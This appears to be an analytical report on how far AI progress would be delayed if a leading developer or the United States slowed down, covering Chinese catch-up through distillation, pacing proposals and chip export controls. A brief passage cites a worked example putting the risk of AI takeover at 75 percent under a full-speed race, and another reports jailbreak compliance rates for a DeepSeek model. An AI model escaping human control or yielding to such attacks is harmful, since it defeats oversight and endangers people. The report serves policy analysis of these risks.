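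The two estimates for the same three companies, however, reflect a real disagreement about other developers. The commenter who guessed 5 to 10 years thought other developers were mostly imitating the leaders or pursuing dead ends. The one who guessed a year or two thought language models had become so promising that other companies would take over the work. Since then, more companies have shown that they can build strong models, which supports the shorter estimate.

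The estimate of a short delay for ChatGPT may be too low. The comment assumes that ChatGPT raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5 percent, and estimates that an increase of this size speeds up AI by a week or two. If the launch drew in much more money than that, cancelling it would have caused a longer delay. The estimate for Anthropic, by contrast, may be too high. A reply to it pointed out that releasing a product three months early does not necessarily bring far more advanced AI three months closer, because research would have continued in private anyway.

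The history of simultaneous invention suggests that one developer's withdrawal would not delay AI for long. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary knowledge, particular inventors matter much less than people suppose. In 1961 Robert Merton went further, arguing that even discoveries made by one person would often have been duplicated if other scientists hadn't dropped their projects when someone published first. If he was right, counting known duplicates understates how replaceable each discoverer was.

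For AI, the closest parallel is the reasoning model. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that by mid-2024, before OpenAI released its reasoning model, every major lab was publishing research on test-time compute, the idea behind such models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's. It seems very likely that someone else would have built one if OpenAI hadn't. But DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked when it finished R1, so the four-month gap doesn't show how long it would have taken without OpenAI's example.

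The historical lists also count some discoveries made years apart as simultaneous. In two standard examples, Isaac Newton developed calculus about ten years before Gottfried Leibniz, and Charles Darwin worked out natural selection about twenty years before Alfred Russel Wallace wrote to him with the same theory. These cases support the claim that someone else would have made the discovery, but a cautious developer would greatly value a ten-year delay.

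Merton also thought that exceptional scientists were hard to replace. In his view, others would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken many people to make them all. A company that repeatedly finds the next useful direction might be similarly hard to replace. If it withdrew, others would still make each advance, but perhaps a little later, and the delays could add up.

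How much a pioneer's withdrawal would delay AI in future depends on what AI still lacks. If existing methods will reach dangerous capabilities with enough chips and money, any rich developer can continue, and the withdrawal delays AI by little more than the pioneer's share of the effort. If several new ideas are still missing, the delay depends heavily on who would have had them. Imagined histories cannot settle this question. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, which is openly fiction, describes a world without the safety-minded founders of today's labs. The public there first meets language models in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared in our world, but that date is a premise of the story.

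### Pressure, copying and example

A close competitor gives a developer reason to hurry. According to the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), developers spend enormous sums on each model and earn much of that back in the few months before rivals catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay costs them money. If Anthropic left, OpenAI could afford to test a new model for longer before releasing it. But it would also inherit many of Anthropic's customers, and might spend the extra income on developing models faster. In Gan's model of three companies, the rivals of a restrained company slow down under some assumptions and speed up under others.

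The rivals would also have less to copy. Followers save effort by learning from the leader, for example through distillation or by using methods they know will work. Suppose the runner-up is 3 months behind and moves 20 percent more slowly with nobody ahead of it. It would need 3 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, and another 15 to make the progress the leader would have made in 12. That is a delay of 6 months, twice the original gap. The delay would be smaller if two or three developers were level at the front, since those that remained could still learn from each other. It could be larger for Chinese developers, which have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

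Less copying and less pressure would both make the delay longer, but a developer's exit could still leave the world less prepared. If the three equal developers each have a safety team of the same size, they do 36 team-months of safety work in 12 months. If one company closes, the other two take 14.7 months to reach the same capabilities but do only 29.4 team-months of safety work. If the company closes everything except its safety team, the total rises to 44.1. So if a developer leaves to gain time for safety work, what happens to its safety researchers may matter more than whether the delay is two months or three. Even if its safety team continued, the team would gradually lose access to the strongest models, which it may need to study the most dangerous behaviour.

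Anthropic expects little benefit from stopping alone. In a June 2026 statement quoted in Channel Insider's *Anthropic Calls for AI Pause as Industry Races Ahead*, it wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said earlier that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and neither remark includes an estimate of the delay. Kaplan's claim is also the stronger one because it denies any benefit, whereas if the new front-runner started two months behind, everyone would have two more months.

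The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the main benefit of a pause would be political. Its author imagines Anthropic stopping capabilities work for three months, moving all its resources to safety, letting outsiders verify this, and asking other labs to join. The author thinks that three months would be too short for distant rivals to catch up, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under great pressure to follow.

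As evidence, the author cites the reaction when Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. The author believes Anthropic's restraint caused more of the stir than the model's hacking abilities did, but the two came together, so the episode cannot separate their effects. One commenter gave a pause by Anthropic a "very low chance of cascading into a global pause" and noted that the company could try it only once.

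### When a developer falls behind

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a large developer falling behind unintentionally. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which scores 133 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scores 147. Meta did not rejoin the leading group until April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, which scored 155. During that year, the best score rose from 147 to 158. This was slightly slower than the rise of about 4 points in the previous four months, but OpenAI's next model raised the best score to 161 two weeks after Muse Spark came out.

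So there is no clear sign that Meta's troubles slowed progress at the frontier. The runner-up method predicts this, because Meta was not in the lead and its absence did not hold back the leader. The episode is weaker evidence against the share method, because Meta kept spending heavily while it was behind and its rivals were expanding quickly. It also doesn't show what would happen if the leading company stopped.

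Meta's recovery also bears on how many companies could replace a developer that withdrew. In spring 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace, and that there was no obvious reason to think Meta would ever build a cutting-edge general model. By early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Meta third in its own ranking of models, behind those two. A company with enough money can apparently return from well behind the frontier in about a year. If both leaders withdrew, the delay might therefore be shorter than their rivals' weakness at the time would suggest, though Meta was able to learn from the leaders' work while it caught up.

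If a developer with several close rivals withdrew, AI would be delayed by a few months at most and perhaps not at all, according to the better-grounded estimates. A delay of years would require several companies to stop together, or the loss of a discovery that nobody else would soon make.

| Method | Result | Main assumption | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the runner-up, from Epoch AI's scores | 7 to 15 weeks if OpenAI had left while leading; none if a follower leaves | The runner-up keeps its pace with nobody ahead | Release dates and public tests can hide the true lead |
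| Share of effort | 2.7 months per year of progress if a third of the effort stops; none if rivals absorb it all | Developers learn from each other, and extra effort has diminishing returns | Nobody has good measurements of those returns or of how much rivals would absorb |
| New paths | 3 to 7 years for OpenAI's early bets; 1 to 10 years if three leading labs stop | Others would not soon make the same bets | Forum opinion, partly about choices that nobody can now undo |
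| Competitive pressure | 3 to 5 months for Anthropic's existence up to 2023 | Earlier products bring advanced AI closer by a similar amount | Forum opinion; rivals may spend a departed competitor's revenue on going faster |
| A developer that fell behind | No clear slowdown while Meta trailed in 2025 and 2026 | Falling behind resembles leaving | Meta was not leading and never stopped spending |

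## What a United States slowdown would do to Chinese AI

If one American developer stops, other American developers are best placed to replace it. A law that slowed all of them would make Chinese companies the most likely replacements. The usual objection to such a law is that China would continue at full speed and take the lead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

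mtslive, in *America First*, points out a tension in this objection. Some of the people who expect China to overtake also say that Chinese models improve by copying American ones. If copying matters a great deal, slower progress in America should mean slower progress in China too.

### How far behind China is

The seven-month average comes from Epoch AI. For each day since 2023, its researchers take the best Chinese model's score and calculate how long ago the best American model was last at that level, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap has ranged from four months to 14, and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model finally passed GPT-4. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That makes the true lead about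 nine months.

The race looks closer on other measures. The defence site War on the Rocks cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, down from 17 percent in 2023. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that China's leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

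These figures differ partly because they measure different things. A gap of 2.7 percent in users' votes can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leaders' scores are rising, and two models can please users about equally while one is much better at long technical tasks. The sources disagree even on coding. Gradient Flow describes the American lead in coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, as large and not closing, while ChinaTalk describes this as the area where China is closest.

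China's standing also depends on when it is measured, because new models come out at intervals. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in hacking ability, according to an expert quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could widen to as much as nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to American models' outputs.

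All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The second number matters more for a slowdown, but it is harder to estimate. It could be much larger than the first if the follower has been getting help from the leader.

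### How following saves effort

ChinaTalk calls this help "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to avoid the wind. The term covers all the ways a follower saves effort by trailing a leader, of which distillation is the best documented.

Distillation is so useful now because American companies increasingly train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This takes a lot of compute. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms spend more than half of their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the successful answers and skip most of the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics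 test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Chinese companies also distill American models on a large scale. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described an Anthropic report that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique. That is true, but it doesn't change the effect of distillation on the gap.

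The other channels are harder to measure:

- **Proven methods.** Followers can copy what a leader has shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with limited public information.
- **Cheaper training material.** Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and for the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk says that sellers often offer the same material more widely, and far more cheaply, a few months later.
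- **Leaks and theft.** Spies can steal methods or a finished model, and researchers talk at parties.
- **Direction.** A source told AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* that without the launch of ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

A slowdown would leave Chinese developers less to distil and fewer new methods to copy, but they could still use methods already proven to work, and spies could still steal whatever the American companies had built.

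### What drafting is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to estimate how much distillation narrows the American lead over China in AI. As ChinaTalk describes the estimate, the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using the little evidence that exists, including DeepSeek's experiments, IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of this lead, or half. The remaining lead is close to the one observed.

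The match is encouraging but limited evidence, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, which a company secretly copying a rival often can't. The conversion from compute to months is also uncertain. Scott Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, and at that rate a sixteenfold advantage would correspond to 14 to 29 months. In another report, IFP puts the American advantage at about tenfold and the present lead at about eight months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. That implies a lead of about 15 months without distillation, from a smaller compute advantage. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times, starts from a gap of three to six months and thinks it could almost double.

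ChinaTalk suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it. Others think distillation is overrated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning that Chinese companies do themselves. He adds that China has plenty of experts who could write the data instead, and that companies distil mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic first reported "very mixed". Large companies may also need distillation less. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* notes that developers inside big technology firms, unlike start-ups, can use data from the rest of the business.

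If Beren is right that distillation is mainly a way to save money, Chinese companies that lost it in a United States slowdown would fall behind for a while and then pay for a substitute.

### A year at half speed

Suppose the American lead is seven months and both countries are advancing at the same speed. The United States then slows to half speed for a year and loses six months of progress. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on the American frontier at all, China loses nothing and the lead falls to one month. If half of Chinese progress depends on the frontier, that part also slows to half speed, so China loses three months and the lead falls to four.

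| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the US frontier | Progress China loses in the year | US lead after the year | Time until the lead is gone at half speed | Time until it is gone if the US stops completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 1 month | 14 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 2.5 | 19 | 9 |
| Half | 3 | 4 | 28 | 14 |
| Three-quarters | 4.5 | 5.5 | 56 | 28 |

In every row, the United States is still ahead after a year, so the world's most capable AI is six months less advanced than it would have been, even if China never slows down. The more Chinese progress relies on American progress, the longer the slowdown can continue before China takes the lead. A complete American stop would delay the frontier by 7 months if Chinese progress didn't rely on American progress at all, and by 14 months if half of it did. Both delays are much longer than the two to three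 and a half months estimated earlier for the exit of a single leading company.

IFP's finding that distillation recovers half of the lead differs slightly from the claim that half of Chinese progress depends on America. The two agree if distillation always closes about half of the gap that the difference in compute would otherwise create. If the United States then spends a year at half speed, that gap shrinks from 13 months to 7 and the actual lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.5, which again sets China back three months. If distillation were instead worth a fixed 6.5 months however close China was, the lead would fall to half a month. The first assumption seems more realistic, since a follower that has nearly caught up has less to copy.

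American companies are trying to stop distillation in any case. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts harvesting answers. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that these measures have cut the data collected by 90 to 99 percent. The Hindustan Times reports that they may cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills, because customers can see the code and the steps a model takes, and a copier can check the code by running it.

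If these measures worked completely, the lead would gradually grow towards IFP's 13 months, and Chinese progress would no longer depend on America's. A year at half speed would then reduce the lead from 13 months to 7. If the United States stopped completely, China would need 13 months to catch up. It would need the same time with distillation, because it would have half as far to go but move half as fast. On these assumptions, blocking distillation gives the United States a larger margin for error but doesn't change how long it could stop before China caught up.

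### Limits on training and delays to release

A government could slow its developers in several ways, which would affect China differently. The most detailed menu is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written soon after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI. It offers four options:

1. A temporary pause, for instance by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers with existing models.
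2. A rule that at least 70 percent of compute serves outside customers and at least 25 percent goes to safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable.
3. A rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on the risk that each company may run, as judged by outside assessors with access to its systems.

The second option requires companies to publish the safety research, with limited exceptions. Regulators would struggle to tell safety work from work that makes models more capable, but a company that used this compute to get ahead would have to share the results with its competitors. The group would start with about 5 percent and raise the share once the rules worked. It would also ban companies from training on data their customers generate, since they could otherwise improve models by serving customers.

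Giving up compute slows progress less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by a little over three months. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute, so its rule leaves the equivalent of 10 percent for development. If companies now use 60 percent of their compute for development, that is a sixfold cut, which would eventually shorten a 13-month lead by over eight months. Less than five months would remain before any drafting, and perhaps two after it. A limit that halved development compute would be much easier to sustain.

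The nine-month rule would slow progress most when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when the group thinks slowing down is most valuable. If the United States leads China by seven to nine months, a nine-month-old American model is about as good as China's newest. American companies would therefore give up most of their advantage in AI-assisted research. They might even fall behind in such research, because they could sell a new model to the public before they were allowed to use it for research themselves, and a Chinese company with access could use it at once.

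Developers that only delay releases keep building at full speed but wait longer before letting the public use new models. This does nothing to postpone dangerous systems inside the companies, but it leaves Chinese companies with older models to copy. Suppose the true American lead is nine months and American companies, which now hold their models back two months longer than Chinese ones, wait another six. If half of Chinese progress depends on released models, China loses three months and the true lead grows to 12. The gap between released models would still shrink from seven months to four, so voters and customers might conclude that China was catching up when it was falling further behind. Chinese companies would still learn some of the new methods before release through theft and gossip.

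Existing safety rules are far milder than any of these options. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander estimated the cost of bills in California and New York that ask large developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and protect whistleblowers. He put the cost of the tests at about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a future OpenAI model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He allowed another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. An American model that could have been ten times the size of China's best would then be 9.8 times the size. By his conversion of compute into time, that is a loss of three to six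 days.

His estimate doesn't cover laws proposed since or the effects of a real slowdown. It does show that an argument against pacing is a weak argument against safety testing. Alexander thinks some safety rules might even lengthen the lead, since the Californian law also makes companies describe how they protect their models from theft.

### Why the AI Futures Project would slow down anyway

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. In the model above, this means that between a third and two-thirds of Chinese progress depends on the frontier. The group thinks the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came too close. China might also choose to regulate,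 either for its own safety or in response to the American slowdown.

Another argument for slowing down is that American companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. If they race to build superhuman AI before they can guard it, China may get it almost immediately. If they slow down and improve their security first, they may have a larger lead over China when that lead matters most.

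In the group's worked example, a race at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of an AI takeover, which is the figure Gan used. Careful pacing while staying ahead of China reduces that risk to about 40 percent. The group offers these numbers only as an illustration and doesn't claim that a lead of this size is enough to make AI safe. They think slowing down alone could provide at most a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or decades.

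### The case that China would overtake

A United States slowdown would give China's own strengths in AI more time to produce results. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to the Hindustan Times, which counts papers at the field's main conference. Chinese developers lead research on making models more efficient, and American companies have adopted some of their techniques. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Chinese companies that could no longer follow American ones might also do more original work. Zhang Yiming, who founded TikTok's owner ByteDance, has already banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

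The shortage of chips is the main reason to doubt that this would happen soon. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American developers have ten to a hundred times as much compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Efficient methods can make up for some of the shortage, but developers with more chips can run more experiments to find such methods, and they can also use the ones that China publishes. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that chip controls constrain a whole industry more than any single training run, so one impressive Chinese model is weak evidence that the shortage has stopped mattering.

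Opponents of a slowdown can also point to open models. Most leading Chinese models are free to download, so they can win customers wherever American companies hold back. This has earned little money so far. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together make about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The safety risk may be more serious than the lost business, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Anthropic cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common method of attack, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is some evidence that Chinese companies would be less careful if they took the lead, though Anthropic competes with them and has an interest in saying so.

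Anthropic also argues that a close race puts pressure on companies and makes governments hesitate to regulate. It thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. A US slowdown that used up most of that lead could leave both countries racing harder when it ended. But the lead does little for safety unless someone is willing to give up some of it to slow down.

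The strongest objection to a slowdown is that the United States may have a shorter lead than it thinks. If the lead is four months and Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, a year of American work at half speed would put China two months ahead. If half of China's progress depends on America's, the United States would keep a one-month lead. A nine-month lead would shrink to between three and six months, depending on how much China relies on American progress. Nobody can measure the gap well enough to rule out China moving ahead, and the theft of a single frontier model could erase the lead immediately.

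The United States also might not notice in time. Chinese developers release new models every few months and can hide what they have in-house. If the United States decided to speed up again, it would need months to produce a better model. These delays would matter most once AI does much of the work of improving AI, because a small lead might then grow quickly. The AI Futures Project wants strong pacing to begin at about that point, when companies can fully automate their programming. Its members' median forecasts for that automation fall between 2027 and 2030.

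## Whether control of chips can hold others back

The shortage of chips that holds China back also limits who else could take over if the leading companies stopped. California's AI safety law counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 of them for 100 days. Only a developer that can get that many chips could build such a model in the leading companies' place.

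A few companies, nearly all in the United States or countries friendly to it, control the steps needed to make such chips. The comparisons in the table come from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), except for Huawei's share, which Epoch AI estimated.

| Step | Who controls it | What China has |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker | Older ASML machines and a domestic prototype of that older type |
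| Leading-edge chip factories | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most American-designed AI chips | SMIC and smaller firms, with about 1/36 of allied capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | CXMT, with about 1/70 of what the rest of the world makes in 2026 |
| Accelerators (processors built for AI) | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | Huawei, with under 4 percent of Nvidia's output of compute in 2026 |
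| Large data centres | Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a few others | Its own builders, but too few chips |
| Power | Local utilities and governments | Several times the generating capacity of the United States |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a short enough wavelength to print very fine details in one pass. China cannot buy EUV machines, so its factories print the finest layers in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet machines, which causes more defects. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips are usable, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. It also cites an analyst who doubts that China will make competitive versions of even the older machines within ten years.

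Memory currently limits Huawei's output of AI chips more than processor manufacturing does. Each chip needs stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and CXMT's expected output for 2026 is enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. SMIC could make tens of millions of the processors a year if it made nothing else, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, but most of them would be useless without enough memory.

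The United States cannot control these chokepoints alone. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so stricter rules would cost the Netherlands money too. China also has its own chokepoint in critical minerals. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026.

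### What export controls have done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. To estimate the effects of different rules in 2026, the Institute for Progress assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. If no American chips reach China and American buyers get three-quarters of American output, the United States adds the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s, or 31 times as much as China. If smugglers take 4 percent of American output to China, China adds 443,000 and the ratio falls to about 12.

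The last column converts each ratio into months, using the institute's rate of 13 months for a sixteenfold advantage, or about three and a quarter months for each doubling.

| Rules in 2026 | US compute added, relative to China's | Lead this would support, before any copying |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban, no smuggling | 31 times | 16 months |
| Full ban, with smuggling | 11 to 12 times | 11 months |
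| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 3.3 to 4 times | 6 months |
| Nvidia sells China 45% | 1.7 to 2.4 times | 2 to 4 months |
| The whole US industry sells freely | From 1.6 times to slightly less than China's | 0 to 2 months |

China provided 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, so the third row is the closest to a world without them. On these figures, even leaky controls add about five months to the American lead, and stopping all smuggling would add about five more. These are projections of one year's new chips. The American advantage in existing chips was smaller, about fivefold in 2025, and it would take several years of such additions to produce the leads in the table. The Institute for Progress later estimated an advantage of 21 to 49 times under a full ban without smuggling, depending on the type of calculation used to compare the chips.

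Astral Codex Ten uses rounded versions of these ratios to argue that some prominent opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, are inconsistent. They say that America must not lose ground to China, yet they support chip sales that would shrink its lead far more than the rules would. The safety bills discussed earlier would shorten the lead by a few days, while unrestricted chip sales would shorten it by most of a year.

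Policy in 2026 did not fit neatly into any row of the table. In January the Commerce Department began to review sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the rule capped shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers, and that the US government approved ten Chinese buyers. The Chinese government then held up many of the imports because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

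Those 600,000 chips provide roughly as much compute as 158,000 B300s, almost as much as the institute expected China to make for itself all year. If Beijing let them all in, the American advantage would fall from about 12 times to about 9 times. The number sold therefore matters more than the decision to sell, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued before the sales began, contrasting a few hundred thousand H200-class chips with several million.

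Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

Smuggling continues, though nobody knows how much. The 4 percent figure is based on the assumption that smugglers take the same share of output as one think tank estimated for 2024. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath in December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huawei illicitly obtained about 2.9 million processors from TSMC before the rules tightened. Every Huawei AI chip that outsiders are known to have taken apart contained TSMC processors and Korean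 memory.

Until recently Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. A cluster of that size would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is strict if officials can enforce it.

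The legal basis for the US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and had asked Congress for new powers to regulate it, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A data-centre operator could cite both facts to challenge the rule in court.

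Huawei's output is growing from a low base. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei's next chip will arrive in early 2027, several months ahead of schedule, and that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia. Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. It estimates that if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

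### How a chokepoint weakens

Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with R times less compute can match today's result after log(R) ÷ log(g) years. A run that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 after about 2.1 years if g = 3, or about 1.3 years if g = 6.

The next table applies this to the run of 10^26 operations over 100 days. It assumes the same H100 chips throughout, each drawing about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server.

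| Chips needed for the same capability | Power | Years from now, if compute needs fall 3 times a year | If they fall 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 37 megawatts | 0 | 0 |
| 2,900 | 3.7 megawatts | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 750 (the limit on rented chips) | 1 megawatt | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 4.2 | 2.6 |

A limit on computing power that stops a dangerous training run this year could permit an equally dangerous one in two or three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and would eventually have to look for clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

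Chip controls can still keep China behind, because American developers also benefit from better methods and use them to go further. The controls can therefore stop China from taking the lead for as long as the United States can maintain them, but they can only delay the point at which someone builds a system above some dangerous level.

Chip controls would delay China for longer if it could get no new chips at all. A country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, and no way to add to it, would need 19 to 30 months to reach the leader's present level through more efficient methods alone. The institute's estimate of 13 months is for a follower that also keeps adding chips. The delay might be even longer than 19 to 30 months, because finding better methods takes compute. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI spent most of its compute in 2024 on research.

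Open-weight models also weaken the controls, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The best ones trailed the closed frontier by four to ten months in the estimates given earlier. If every frontier developer stopped, anyone with a modest cluster could still take a model from slightly behind the frontier and train it further. That costs far less than training one from scratch, though nobody has shown that small groups could push such a model well past the old frontier. A halt protects more if it covers the publication of new weights.

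Nvidia has long argued that the controls are self-defeating because they give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei already sells everything it can make, and that Beijing will favour domestic chips whatever Washington does. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the second point. The reply is strong for the next few years, while shortages of chipmaking machines and memory limit Huawei's output, but weaker for the 2030s, when today's investment in Chinese suppliers may have eased those shortages.

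The controls could also disappear for political reasons. The US government reversed its policy on the H200 within a few years, and any president can do so again under current law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would make it harder for future presidents to relax the controls, but none of the three had yet become law.

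### Checking a joint limit

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want to verify that the other was complying. The most developed method is to check where chips are. A server at a known location can send a chip a coded challenge, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server.

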